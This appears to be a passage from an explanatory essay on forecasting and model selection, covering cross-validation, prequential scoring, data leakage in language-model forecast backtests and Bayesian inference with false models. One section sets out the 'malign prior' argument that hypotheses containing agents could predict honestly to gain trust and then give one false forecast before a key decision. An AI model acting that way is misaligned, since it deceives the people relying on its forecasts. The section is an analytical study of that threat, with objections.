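This protection weakens when people reuse the held-out data. If a researcher tests 1,000 models on the same 2,500 examples and reports the best, the term rises to about 0.044. Bailey and colleagues object that the method does not account for earlier trials, and that financial researchers have usually had access to the whole record. As an exception, they praise Leinweber and Sisk, who presented a strategy at a conference and announced that in six months they would publish its results on data that did not exist yet.

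Held-out data also can't be used for fitting, which is a serious loss when data are few. Cross-validation reduces this loss by dividing the data into, say, ten parts. The engineer fits the model to nine parts, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test. The average of the ten scores estimates the accuracy of the fitting method on new data.

Cross-validation can badly overstate accuracy on a time series, because the training data may include days just before and just after the test days. In the earlier example of 20-toss averages, neighbouring values differ by at most 0.05, so if the engineer holds out scattered days, a model can fill each gap by copying a neighbour. Copying is useless for forecasting 20 days ahead, because that day's average shares no tosses with today's. The engineer should instead train only on days before the test period and leave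 a gap between the two as long as the forecast horizon.

Even with independent data, standard cross-validation can still choose the wrong model however large the sample, a known problem that Navarro (2019) points out. In large samples, cross-validation that tests on one observation at a time makes nearly the same choices as Akaike's criterion. If the simpler of two models is true and the other has one needless parameter, both methods choose the larger model about 16% of the time. This does little harm to forecasts, because with a lot of data the needless parameter's estimate will be close to its correct value of zero.

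*To select or not to select?* (2026) recommends using a large model instead of selecting among models, with priors that remain sensible as the model grows. For example, if the weights on 100 cues each have a prior variance of 1, the prior implies that forecasts will vary far more than with one cue, perhaps absurdly so. Dividing each variance by the number of cues prevents this. If dropping cues improves the forecasts, a bad prior of this sort may be the reason.

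### Scoring each forecast on earlier data only

In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed a different way of grading models, which he called "prequential", a blend of "predictive" and "sequential". For each observation in the record, the forecaster fits the model only to the earlier data, forecasts the observation and receives a score. The model's grade is the sum of these scores.

The eight tosses 00100010 include two 1s, so a forecaster who sees the whole record estimates the probability of a 1 as 1/4, which gives a log loss of 6.49 bits. Assuming a fair coin gives a loss of 8 bits, so the fitted model seems better by 1.5 bits. For the prequential score, the forecaster estimates the probability before each toss from the earlier tosses alone, using the formula for the leaves of a context tree. This gives the first 0 a probability of 1/2, the second 0 a probability of 3/4, and the 1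 at the third toss a probability of only 1/6. The total loss over the eight tosses is 8.37 bits, so someone who had used this method to forecast them would have done slightly worse than by assuming a fair coin.

This score turns retrodiction into a test of prediction, because no forecast can use the observation it is scored on. It needs no separate penalty for parameters, since a model with many parameters makes poor forecasts until it has learned their values. It doesn't require independent data either. Each observation tests the model before the model trains on it, so no data has to be held out.

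A Bayesian mixture's score for a model family is already prequential, because the mixture's probability for a whole sequence is the product of its successive forecasts. The regret bound from the first section therefore needs no correction for overfitting.

Prequential scoring doesn't by itself correct for choosing among many forecasters. The 1,000 worthless rules have no parameters to estimate, so the best of them still scores about 60%. Scoring the whole procedure, including the choice of rule, corrects for this. Someone who each day followed the rule with the best record up to the day before would have been right about half the time, which would show that the procedure had no skill.

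The method also fails if its designer has already studied the full record and built that knowledge into the model. It takes more computing too, since a daily forecaster with 50 years of prices would fit the model 12,600 times, or 600 times if it refits monthly. The sum also includes early forecasts made from very little data, so it can understate how well a model that needs a lot of data would do now.

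### Does predicting a fact count for more than accommodating it?

Philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about whether a theory gains more support from a fact it predicted than from one its author already knew and built into it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) recounts the debate. William Whewell held that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising can't have done so by chance. John Stuart Mill replied that such successes impress only the ignorant. John Maynard Keynes thought the timing was irrelevant, but that people who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have other good reasons for it.

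Patrick Maher uses a thought experiment to argue that predicting data supports a theory more than fitting the theory to data already seen. One person watches 99 coin tosses, then recites the results and predicts heads for the next toss. Another person states all 100 results in advance, and the first 99 turn out to be right. Both now endorse the same theory, but most people trust the second person's forecast of toss 100 far more. Someone guessing would get 99 tosses right with probability 2^−99, so the second person very probably has a reliable method. The first person's success with the 99 tosses is no evidence of such a method, because anyone could have recited them.

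Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, suggest that accommodating data is flawed only when the scientist fails to guard against overfitting. On this view, a successful prediction is valuable partly as evidence of how the scientist built the theory. We need that evidence less if we can check directly that the scientist balanced fit against simplicity.

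Climate modellers don't know exactly how strongly aerosols, small particles in the air, cool the planet, so they often tune this quantity until the model matches past temperatures. Steele and Werndl (2013) argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* that the same temperatures can still count as evidence for the model, which many climate scientists deny. They cite a study by Danny Harvey and Robert Kaufmann that compared models with only human influences on the climate to models that also included natural ones. The same temperature record narrowed the range of plausible aerosol effects and favoured the models with natural influences, because all the best-fitting versions included them.

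Steele and Werndl's argument relies on comparing average fits instead of best fits. They treat a tunable model as a mixture of all its settings. For the eight tosses above, the averaged loss of "coin of unknown bias" is 8.37 bits, and that of "fair coin" is 8. The tosses favour the fair coin by a factor of about 1.3, and they also show which biases are more likely if the coin isn't fair. Using the tosses for both purposes doesn't count any of them twice. This average is the prequential score, so a Bayesian can accept that only predictions test a model and still use all the data for tuning.

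The philosopher John Worrall defends the stricter rule that data used to set a theory's free parameters can't support the general theory. *Model-Selection Theory* (Steele and Werndl, 2016) shows that this rule holds in some cases without noise. Suppose two models, each with three free parameters, are equally plausible, and so are all their parameter settings. Three data points determine each model's parameters but favour neither model. In the paper's example, the models then predict 10 and 11.1 for a fourth point, and a measured value of 10 refutes the second model. When the data are noisy, tuning never finishes, and there is no clean division between the data used for tuning and testing.

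Double-counting is an error when the evidence has already influenced the prior weights. Steele and Werndl compare this to a detective who suspects a guest because of an earring at the scene, then cites the same earring as new proof. Climate modellers know the temperature record when they decide which models to develop. Treating the surviving models as if they had been chosen without that knowledge would overstate their support, because it ignores the discarded models, which are like unreported trials in a backtest.

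In a different approach, which Deborah Mayo calls severe testing, data support a hypothesis only if they would probably have shown it to be false if it were. Mayo (2008) describes procedures that construct a hypothesis to fit data and then report the same data as support for it. The search through 8,800 trading rules is not a severe test, because it would almost certainly have found an impressive rule in any random series. Tuning a single number to thousands of measurements may be a severe test, since a false model would probably still fit badly.

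### Fit and forecasts in the Makridakis competitions

Since 1982, Spyros Makridakis has organised forecasting competitions that test methods on real data. Entrants receive the earlier part of each series, and the organisers keep the later part for scoring. The first competition used 1,001 series, mostly from business and economics. Statistically sophisticated methods were not generally more accurate than simple ones such as exponential smoothing, a weighted average in which recent values count for more.

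In 2018 Makridakis, Evangelos Spiliotis and Vassilios Assimakopoulos compared machine learning with eight traditional statistical methods on 1,045 monthly series from the third competition. The traditional methods gave better forecasts at every horizon. LSTM networks fitted the past data more closely than simpler neural networks did, but forecast less accurately. In the fourth competition, which had 100,000 series, all six entries that used only machine learning did worse than an average of three smoothing methods.

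The fifth competition, in 2020, reversed this result. Machine learning methods took the top places in forecasting more than 40,000 related series of Walmart sales. They could learn from thousands of products at once, which gave them far more data for each parameter than a single short series would. The organisers also attributed the success partly to careful cross-validation, in which entrants tested their methods on the most recent weeks of the data. Complex methods can forecast very well, but people have to choose them by their results on later data, not by how closely they match the data used to fit them.

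### When a language model already knows the answer

Researchers also backtest language models by asking them to forecast events whose outcomes the researchers already know. The test is fair only if the model has learned nothing from after the date of the question. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways later information can leak in.

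The choice of questions can reveal the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, and a researcher uses the question for a backtest in 2025. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so an answer already known in 2025 can only be "no". Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way. They recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

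Search engines leak information about later events even when the user restricts them to old pages, because the ranking reflects what people later found important. A search for "wuhan" limited to pages from before December 2018 prominently showed the city's Institute of Virology, which became world-famous only with the pandemic. Simple keyword search avoids this problem but is worse at finding useful material.

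Questions about the same period often depend on one event, so a forecaster can get the best score by gambling on it. Suppose the answers to 100 questions all depend on an election with even odds. An honest forecaster gives each answer a probability of 50% and has a squared error of 0.25. A gambler who treats one candidate's victory as certain has an error of 0 or 1, which averages 0.5, twice the honest forecaster's error. But if different gamblers pick different candidates, whoever picked the winner has an error of 0 and comes first. Researchers have to test forecasters over several separate periods, each with its own starting date, to identify the gamblers.

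The model's training data may also include the outcome. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) reports that telling the model to ignore later events doesn't work, because language models can't reliably identify which of their knowledge dates from before the question. The paper proposes splitting the model's reasoning into single claims, checking the date of each, and basing the forecast only on those that date from before the question.

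A common test for leakage compares a model's scores on events before and after its training cutoff, the date at which its training data end. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) showed that this test is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that resolved at least 30 days after their cutoffs, so the models could not have memorised the outcomes. Four of the five still did significantly better on the older questions. A model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff, and this raises its scores on older questions, as leakage would. Zhang and Stadie proved that no amount of data on forecasts and outcomes alone can separate the two effects.

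They therefore looked for a sudden drop in performance at the cutoff, because memorised outcomes stop at that date, while legitimate knowledge should become outdated gradually. To check the method, they trained two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's text also included the outcomes of some of the questions. The method found a clear drop in that copy and no significant drop in the other. One document per question lowered the squared error by about 0.01, and 64 lowered it by 0.063.

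Even a partial memory of an outcome can greatly reduce a model's error. Suppose a model with no memory of an event would give it a probability of 40%, and the event happened. Its squared error would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the error falls to 0.09. Perfect recall would reduce it to zero, so the vague memory brings three quarters of that improvement. Leakage reduces error most on surprising outcomes, where a forecast made without it would have been far off. In the experiment, the benefit was 13 times as large on the hardest fifth of the questions as on the easiest fifth.

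When Zhang and Stadie compared four leading models with models from other developers, they found no significant drop at any of the cutoffs. The test could miss effects smaller than about 0.05 to 0.11, so these results don't rule out leakage. A more sensitive comparison for one of the four, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed a drop of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. This comparison used forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made before the outcomes were known. Such live forecasts can't contain leaked outcomes, but researchers may have to wait months or years to score them.

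## Models that fit the past equally well but disagree about the future

All the corrections for overfitting compare models by their forecasts of recorded data, so they can't help choose between two models whose forecasts have been identical so far but will differ later.

In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the standard example. An object is "grue" if it is green and first observed before 2030, or blue and not observed before 2030. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but the second implies that an emerald first observed in 2030 will be blue.

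Neither hypothesis has an adjustable parameter, so Akaike's criterion gives them the same score. Testing them on held-out emeralds doesn't help, because those observations also date from before 2030. Their prequential scores are equal at every step. Stating both hypotheses in advance makes no difference, since both predict every emerald's color correctly until 2030.

### Does the simpler hypothesis win?

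Solomonoff induction seems to have an answer, since it gives more weight to shorter programs. Neth tests this answer on a row of ten zeros. In Python, a two-line program prints zeros forever, while a program that prints ten zeros and then ones needs a counter and takes six lines. If the two programs are 10 and 30 bits long and are the only candidates, the odds that the next symbol is a 0 are 2^20 to 1, or about a million to one. The ten zeros have no effect on these odds, because both programs predicted all of them.

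But the length of a program depends on which operations the language treats as basic, as Goodman had already argued about words. A language could have two basic symbols, A, which stands for 0 in the first ten places and for 1 afterwards, and B, which stands for the reverse. "Always A" is then a short program that prints ten zeros and then ones, while a program that prints zeros forever has to count ten As and then switch to B. If "always 0" now takes 30 bits and "always A" takes 10, the odds are a million to one that the next symbol is a 1. Mentioning the tenth place in the definition of A doesn't by itself make A artificial, because any definition of 0 in terms of A and B has to mention it too.

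If the eleventh symbol is a 0, a forecaster who uses this odd language loses about 20 bits on it, and the rival is ruled out. As with any change of language, the total extra loss is at most a fixed number of bits, but the language may favour a new switch at each of many later dates.

Neth accepts that forecasters with different languages converge in the long run (though computable approximations may not), but points out that this gives us no reason to expect a green emerald after any particular number of green ones. Goodman proposed trusting terms that people have already used in many successful predictions, which favors "green" over "grue". Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland propose measuring program length from an agent's existing information, which has a similar effect because someone who already has the concept of green can specify it in very few bits. Both proposals explain why we expect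 green emeralds, but by the same reasoning people who had always spoken of "grue" would expect blue ones, and until 2030 their predictions would have been just as successful as ours.

### Acting on forecasts that nobody has tested

A forecaster soon finds out if its prediction of the eleventh symbol is wrong, because the symbol arrives whatever the forecaster does. But an agent that chooses its own actions may never see the result that would show its model is wrong, or may see it only after making a serious mistake.

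Training constrains only the forecasts that it scores, so two predictors can both have the lowest possible log loss and still disagree completely about an action that nobody took in training. In an example from Suwandi, a safe action succeeds half the time and a second action succeeds 90% of the time. If the training data contain only the safe action, a model can give the second action a 10% chance of success without increasing its log loss. A planner that relies on this model will always choose the safe action, so it will never get the data that would correct the estimate.

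A planner also tends to choose actions whose payoffs its model overestimates. Suppose there are 100 untried actions, each with a true payoff of 0.5, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest estimate will be about 0.75 on average, but the planner that chooses that action gets only 0.5. The same error occurs when someone searches through worthless trading rules and picks the one that happened to perform best. Here, however, a longer record of the same kind doesn't reduce the error, because it contains none of the untried actions.

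In another of Suwandi's examples, the model is wrong about a case that rarely appears in training. An agent sets 20 switches and then may receive a reward. The chance of a reward is 1/2 for every combination except "all off", where it is 1/4. The model is right about every other combination but puts the chance for "all off" at 3/4. If the training data come from random settings, "all off" turns up about once in a million episodes, and the error raises the average log loss by less than a millionth of a bit. Almost nobody would notice it in a test on random settings. But the planner compares all the combinations, picks "all off" and halves its chance of a reward.

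Suwandi proved a bound on how far a model can misjudge a plan. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and η is the model's average excess log loss per training episode, in bits. A situation counts as poorly covered if the plan reaches it more than c times as often as the behaviour in the training data did. If δ is the probability that the plan enters such a situation, the plan's expected payoff according to the model differs from its expected payoff according to the ideal mixture by at most

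δ + √(0.35·c·η)

With η = 0.0001, c = 100 and δ = 2%, the bound is 0.02 + 0.06, or about 0.08. It holds for every c of at least 1. A higher c means fewer situations count as poorly covered, but it also increases the square root.

For the 20 switches, the plan reaches "all off" about a million (2^20) times as often as random settings do. If c is smaller than 2^20, δ is 1 and the bound is useless. If c is 2^20, δ is zero and the square root is 0.52. The model's actual error is 0.5, so the bound is nearly exact here, and a tiny η does almost nothing to limit the error.

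To bound the planner's loss from trusting its model, we have to add the bounds for the plan it chooses and the best plan available. In the example with the safe action, the model is exactly right about the plan the agent chooses. The loss of 0.4 comes from the model's error about the better plan, which the training data don't cover at all.

### When people respond to a policy

The economist Robert Lucas described a version of this problem in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). Governments used statistical models of past behaviour to forecast the effects of new policies. Lucas objected that people's behaviour depends partly on what they expect the government to do, so a new policy can change the relationships held fixed in the models.

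Suppose that in the past, inflation was 1% a year when unemployment was 5.5%, and one point higher for each point that unemployment was lower. Under one model, this trade-off is permanent. Under another, the 1% is the inflation that people expect, and it changes once they get used to a different rate. The two models fit the past equally well if people expected 1% throughout. If the government then holds unemployment at 3.5%, the first model predicts inflation of 3% every year. The second predicts 3% in the first year, 5% in the second, when people have come to expect 3%, and 7% in the third.

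Something like this happened in the United States. In 1960 Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow estimated from past data that keeping unemployment down to 3% might mean inflation of 4 to 5% a year. They warned that the relationship could shift, but many people took their curve to show options the government could choose from. In 1963 unemployment was about 5.7% and prices rose by about 1.3%. In 1971, after several years of higher inflation, unemployment was similar, at about 5.9%, but prices rose by about 4.4%. The jump in oil prices that made matters worse came only in 1973. A closer fit to the data of the 1950s would not have revealed the shift, but Edmund Phelps and Milton Friedman had predicted it in the late 1960s by reasoning about how workers and firms set wages.

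Lucas recommended modelling how people form expectations and make decisions, in the hope that these change less than the behaviour they produce. A relationship found in past data can also survive a change of policy if people have no reason to respond to the change, but the data don't show whether it will.

### Orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. For a single planet circling a star, both accounts give the same path. Newton's also applies to falling apples, tides and planets that pull on each other. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

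They trained a Transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, to predict the planets' next positions. On systems it had never seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. A hundred steps ahead, its squared error was still about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planets stay where they are.

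Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further to output the force on a planet, using a small number of correct examples. A network whose earlier predictions were based on Newton's law should need only a few. For our own solar system, they supplied 1% of the true forces, and the network predicted the rest poorly. In a larger test, they gave it examples from thousands of systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's. In one, the force depended on the cosine of a cosine of a mass and not on distance. A simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities led the program to the correct law all five times.

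Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network relied on separate rules of thumb for particular tasks instead of one general law. They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they had one network reconstruct the board, it often got the pieces wrong but still produced a board with the right legal next moves. Training had rewarded it only for predicting the next move, and two boards with the same legal moves are nearly interchangeable for that purpose.

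The orbit data did little to favor Newton's laws over other models. The simulation left out the planets' pull on each other, so every orbit was an exact ellipse, and a network could have predicted them all by continuing ellipses.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that the trained network had learned this only roughly. A circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds of points, which makes it hard to work out a distance, let alone a force.

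They gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training, so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. Newton's law needs only two. If r₀ and r₁ are the last two positions and a is the acceleration caused by the star's pull at r₁, the next position after a short time step Δt is approximately

r₂ = 2r₁ − r₀ + a·Δt²

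| Past positions visible | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The figures measure how accurately Liu and colleagues could read each quantity from the network's internal activity. The network calculated something very close to Newton's force when given two positions, but fitted an ellipse when given a hundred. The network that fitted ellipses made better long-range forecasts, because a long record makes it less sensitive to noise. Someone choosing between the networks by their forecasts would therefore have rejected the one that approximated Newton's force.

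Liu and colleagues suspect that the force-based network would work better in unfamiliar situations, but they call this speculation. Their result also depended on prior knowledge of physics. They limited the network to two positions because Newton's law needs two, and they found the force inside the network because they knew to look for it.

### Hypotheses that predict well until it matters

A hypothesis like "grue" changes its predictions on an arbitrary date. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that Solomonoff's universal mixture also gives weight to hypotheses containing agents who deliberately change the predictions. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) sets out the argument in detail.

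The universal mixture penalises programs for their length but not for their running time, so it includes short programs that simulate entire universes. Intelligent beings might evolve in some of these. They could work out that a simple feature of their universe, such as the state of one cell, serves as the program's output and so affects the forecasts of anyone who uses the universal mixture. If they wanted to influence a user, they could simulate the user's world, output correct predictions for a long time so that their program gains weight in the mixture, and then output a false one just before an important decision.

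Xu estimates that a program for a universe with intelligent life might take only 10 to 1,000 bytes. A program that predicts a particular user's observations also has to specify which observations to print, which could take far more, perhaps a million bytes. The beings might have an advantage here because they can concentrate on users who are about to make important decisions using a suitable version of the mixture. Xu guesses that this is worth a factor of a billion to a trillion, or 30 to 40 bits of program length.

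One objection is that a program that predicts honestly and then switches must be longer than one that only predicts honestly. This is true of a program that contains the switching date, like the six-line program above. Xu replies that the beings' program doesn't contain the date. The beings choose when to switch, and their choice follows from the laws of their universe, so it adds nothing to the program's length.

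Beings with different aims might also cancel each other out. But weight falls exponentially with length, so Xu thinks a single simple universe could dominate any given decision.

The regret bound limits the damage, because a hypothesis loses weight when it predicts badly. Suppose the malign hypothesis has 99% of the weight and an honest one has 1%. If the malign hypothesis gives a probability of only 1% to a symbol that the honest one predicted with certainty, the malign hypothesis's share falls to about 50% after one step. It therefore can't mislead the user many times. But one false forecast may be enough to cause serious harm if the decision based on it is irreversible, and the bound doesn't restrict when the errors occur.

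The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, raises the more basic difficulty that nobody in a computable universe can use the universal mixture, and beings inside a program can't simulate anyone who does. They could only try to influence a computable substitute, which would have to penalise slow programs to be practical. The beings' own program is extremely slow, since it has to simulate a universe full of irrelevant galaxies before it produces any useful output. Under the variant speed prior of Filan and colleagues, taking 2^300 steps reduces a program's weight as much as adding 300 bits to its length, which would far outweigh an advantage of 40 bits.

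The beings would also have to simulate a user who is running the beings' own program, so the simulation would always lag behind the user. A commenter replied that they might not need an exact simulation. An expert on a panel of ten can guess how a government will weigh the panel's advice without simulating the government. Nostalgebraist agrees that the argument depends on whether beings can understand a prediction method well enough to steer it with less computation than the method uses, and finds no earlier presentation that addresses this question.

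In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Cole Wyeth (2025) came to take the argument more seriously, because Solomonoff induction doesn't account for any real predictor being part of the world it predicts, but still has many reservations. Xu's figures are guesses, and nobody has shown that such hypotheses would have much weight in a method that people could run. Christiano nevertheless applies much the same argument to neural networks, which are also biased towards some hypotheses before they are trained on any data.

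### How to separate models that agree so far

An agent that wants to distinguish between models that agree under one set of conditions has to create or find a situation in which their forecasts differ, because more data from the same conditions can't tell them apart.

In the example with 20 switches, the agent could try "all off" before relying on it. Each trial gives an average of 0.79 bits of evidence about whether the chance is 1/4 or 3/4, so ten trials typically favour the right value by about 240 to 1. With random settings, the agent would need about ten million episodes to get ten such trials. For the orbit networks, the equivalent test would be to add a second planet heavy enough to disturb the first. Such experiments require a setting in which the agent can tolerate a bad result, which rules them out for some of the most important decisions.

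When experiments are impossible, researchers can sometimes compare places where conditions already differ. In 1973 Lucas compared 18 countries with different histories of inflation. In the United States, where total spending had been fairly stable, an unexpected rise in spending mostly increased production. In Argentina, where spending had swung wildly, an unexpected rise almost entirely increased prices. This pattern would arise if people adjust to what they have experienced, but not if the trade-off between inflation and unemployment were permanent.

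No experiment before 2030 can test what emeralds will look like in 2030, so we have to rely on what we know about why they are green. Emeralds are green mainly because they contain traces of chromium, which absorbs some colours of light and lets others through. If newly found emeralds were blue, either their composition would be different or chromium would absorb light differently. A change in how chromium absorbs light could also affect rubies, which are red because of the same element. This doesn't refute "grue", since one can suppose that the laws of light and matter also change in 2030. But that change would have to fit everything else that depends on those laws.

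Even knowledge of a mechanism can fail outside the conditions in which people have tested it. In the 1840s Uranus was drifting from its calculated path. Urbain Le Verrier assumed that Newton's law was right and worked out where an unseen planet would have to be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet, close to the Sun, to explain a small discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for it for decades without success. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that the discrepancy arose because Newton's law is slightly wrong so near the Sun.

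## Combining models that are all known to be false

Astronomers still calculate most orbits with Newton's law, although they have known for a century that it is slightly wrong. Many forecasters know that every model they have is wrong. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) give a general reason to expect this. An agent that is part of the world it predicts has to use models that fit inside that world, but a complete model would have to describe the agent as well. *Embedded World-Models*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that the agent's description of itself would then have to be as big as the agent. The models an agent can run therefore usually don't include a true one.

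### What the probability of a false model means

A probability normally expresses how strongly an agent believes that something is true. So an agent that knows a model is false should give it probability zero, and updating by Bayes' rule can never raise that probability. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Vassend, 2018) calls this the interpretive problem. One of its examples is a formula that estimates a storm's maximum wind speed from its minimum air pressure. The formula relies on physically impossible assumptions, so every version of it is false, but statisticians still give the versions positive probabilities and update them on data.

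One could instead give the probability to the statement "this model is the best on the list", which may well be true. Vassend objects that such statements can't be used to forecast anything. For example, "40% is the best figure on the list" doesn't give heads a probability, as "the coin lands heads 40% of the time" does, so Bayes' rule can't be applied to it. He therefore still gives each model a probability, but interprets it as the probability that the model is closer to the truth than any other on the list.

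Which models count as close to the truth depends on the agent's purpose. Suppose an engineer fits a straight line to the relation between pressure and wind speed, which is really a curve. If a building has to withstand the wind, the line's largest error matters most. The engineer can then rule out steep lines in advance, because wind speed changes only slowly with pressure. If only the smallest error mattered, any line that crossed the curve would count as perfect, and steep lines would start with the most weight because they are more likely to cross it. Two people with the same knowledge but different aims can therefore reasonably choose different prior weights.

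Sprenger (2019), in *Conditional Degree of Belief and Bayesian Inference*, interprets the probability assigned to a model as the probability it would have if one of the models on the list were true. Vassend argues that this reading is equivalent to the one based on closeness to the truth, because ranking models by closeness to the truth also ranks imaginary worlds by similarity to ours. Niiniluoto (2022), in *Vassend on Verisimilitude and Counterfactual Probabilities*, finds this basically correct but says the technical details need repair. Sprenger also warns against using the resulting forecasts without adjustment. An engineer who calculates a cannonball's path from gravity alone still has to correct for air resistance, using knowledge from outside the model.

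Neither reading explains why an agent should average the models' forecasts using these weights. Suppose a coin lands heads 49% of the time, and the agent has only two models, one that puts the chance of heads at 40% and one that puts it at 60%. The 40% model is closer to the truth, so an agent that learned this would give it all the weight and forecast 40%. Weights of 55% on the 40% model and 45% on the 60% model would give the correct forecast of 49%.

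Another answer justifies the weights by their usefulness for forecasting. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews work by Pier Giovanni Bissiri and colleagues, who showed that Bayes' rule chooses the weights q that minimise

(average past log loss of the models, weighted by q) + KL(q‖prior weights)

The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises moving far from the prior. Suppose two models start with equal weights and one loses 2 bits more than the other. Keeping the weights equal gives an average extra loss of 1 bit and no penalty, while moving all the weight to the better model gives no extra loss and a penalty of 1 bit, so the total is 1 bit either way. Bayes' rule sets the weights at 4/5 and 1/5, which gives an average extra loss of 0.4 bits and a penalty of 0.28 bits, for a total of 0.68 bits. This calculation doesn't require either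 model to be true, but an agent has to accept that the sum measures what it wants.

The weights can also represent bets on which model will do best, which an agent can place without believing that any of the models is true. The agent divides a sum of money among the models, then splits each model's share between 0 and 1 in proportion to that model's forecast. Money on the symbol that appears doubles, and the rest is lost. If a model gave that symbol a probability of p, its money is multiplied by 2p, so the models' shares of the total change exactly as Bayesian weights do.

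### Bayesian updating without a true model

Under fairly general conditions, Bayesian updating moves the weight towards the model with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. Jewson notes that more data reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't fix misspecification. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, cite a 1966 result that if several models tie for the smallest divergence, the weight can alternate between them forever.

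Suppose someone flips a fair coin 10,000 times to compare two equally wrong models, "heads 40%" and "heads 60%". Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 60% model by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. A split of 5,034 to 4,966 gives odds of 1.5^68, or about 940 billion to one (40 bits), in favour of one of the models, and about half of such experiments produce a split at least that uneven. After another 10,000 flips, there is about one chance in four that the odds will favour the other model.

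This false confidence makes the forecasts worse. The mixture soon forecasts close to 40% or 60% most of the time, and over 10,000 flips it loses about 270 bits more than "fair coin". An agent that kept the weights equal would have forecast 50% throughout and had the same loss as "fair coin".

Misspecification also slows learning when one of the false models is better than the other. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, consider a coin that lands heads 60% of the time and the models "heads 20%" and "heads 80%". After 50 flips, the worse model fits the flips at least as well as the better one about 10% of the time. This would happen thousands of times less often if the 80% model were true.

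Adding every bias between the two models to the list solves the coin problem. If the models are 40% and 60%, an agent that averages over all the biases in between, with equal prior weight, loses only about 3 bits more than the fair-coin model over 10,000 flips. In general, this solution requires listing every possible blend of the models, which is rarely practical.

### When the mixture is too good at log loss

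Grünwald and van Ommen found a more serious failure in ordinary regression. In their simplest experiment, they flipped a fair coin for each data point. After heads, the point had a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus noise. After tails, it was exactly at zero in both directions. The models were polynomial curves of degree up to 50, with the same amount of noise everywhere. The noise actually varied between points, but the models still included the correct curve, a flat line at height zero.

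With 100 data points, the Bayesian average was a wavy curve that predicted badly. The points at zero caused the problem, even though they lay exactly on the right line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian updating worked well.

In a larger experiment, the models could use up to 50 cues, of which only four mattered. Over the first 100 observations, the mixture's squared error was about three times that of the best model. With 100 cues, the mixture took much longer to recover. When the noise assumption was true, the extra cues made almost no difference. Grünwald and van Ommen suspect that with infinitely many cues the mixture would never recover. Grünwald and John Langford had already proved that this can happen in a more artificial classification problem.

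The mixture's log loss stayed low, as the regret bound guarantees, and for about the first 100 observations it was lower than that of the best single model. The complicated curves passed close to the points at zero and predicted very little noise there, which gave them a very low log loss on half the data. This more than offset their errors elsewhere. For any single model in this experiment, a nearly optimal log loss implies a nearly optimal squared error, but this doesn't hold for a mixture of models.

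Such a large advantage over every single model is a warning sign that the prior or the models are wrong. If both had been right, the mixture would have had less than a one in ten trillion chance of leading by as much as it did after about 90 observations.

The repair is to update more slowly. The agent multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to each observation, raised to a power η between 0 and 1 called the learning rate. Ordinary updating uses η = 1. The model with the greatest weight is the one MDL would choose with λ = 1/η. Suppose a faulty instrument records every coin toss twice and the models treat the two records as independent. Ordinary updating then counts each toss twice, and setting η = 1/2 exactly corrects this.

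The right value of η is rarely so obvious, so Grünwald and van Ommen chose it from the data with a method called SafeBayes. It scores each candidate value on predictions of each observation from the earlier ones, but uses the average of the models' separate losses instead of the loss of their averaged forecast, so the agent can't get a good score by blending bad models. For example, if two models give the actual outcome probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, an even mix of their forecasts has a loss of 1 bit, while their separate losses average 1.74 bits.

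SafeBayes chose a learning rate of about 0.4 for the polynomials and predicted well, while Akaike's criterion and several forms of cross-validation had severe problems on the same data. When the models were right, SafeBayes was usually only slightly worse than ordinary updating. However, Grünwald and van Ommen deliberately chose a difficult case, and they say that further study is needed to determine whether real data cause similar failures. They also recommend ordinary updating for anyone who cares only about log loss.

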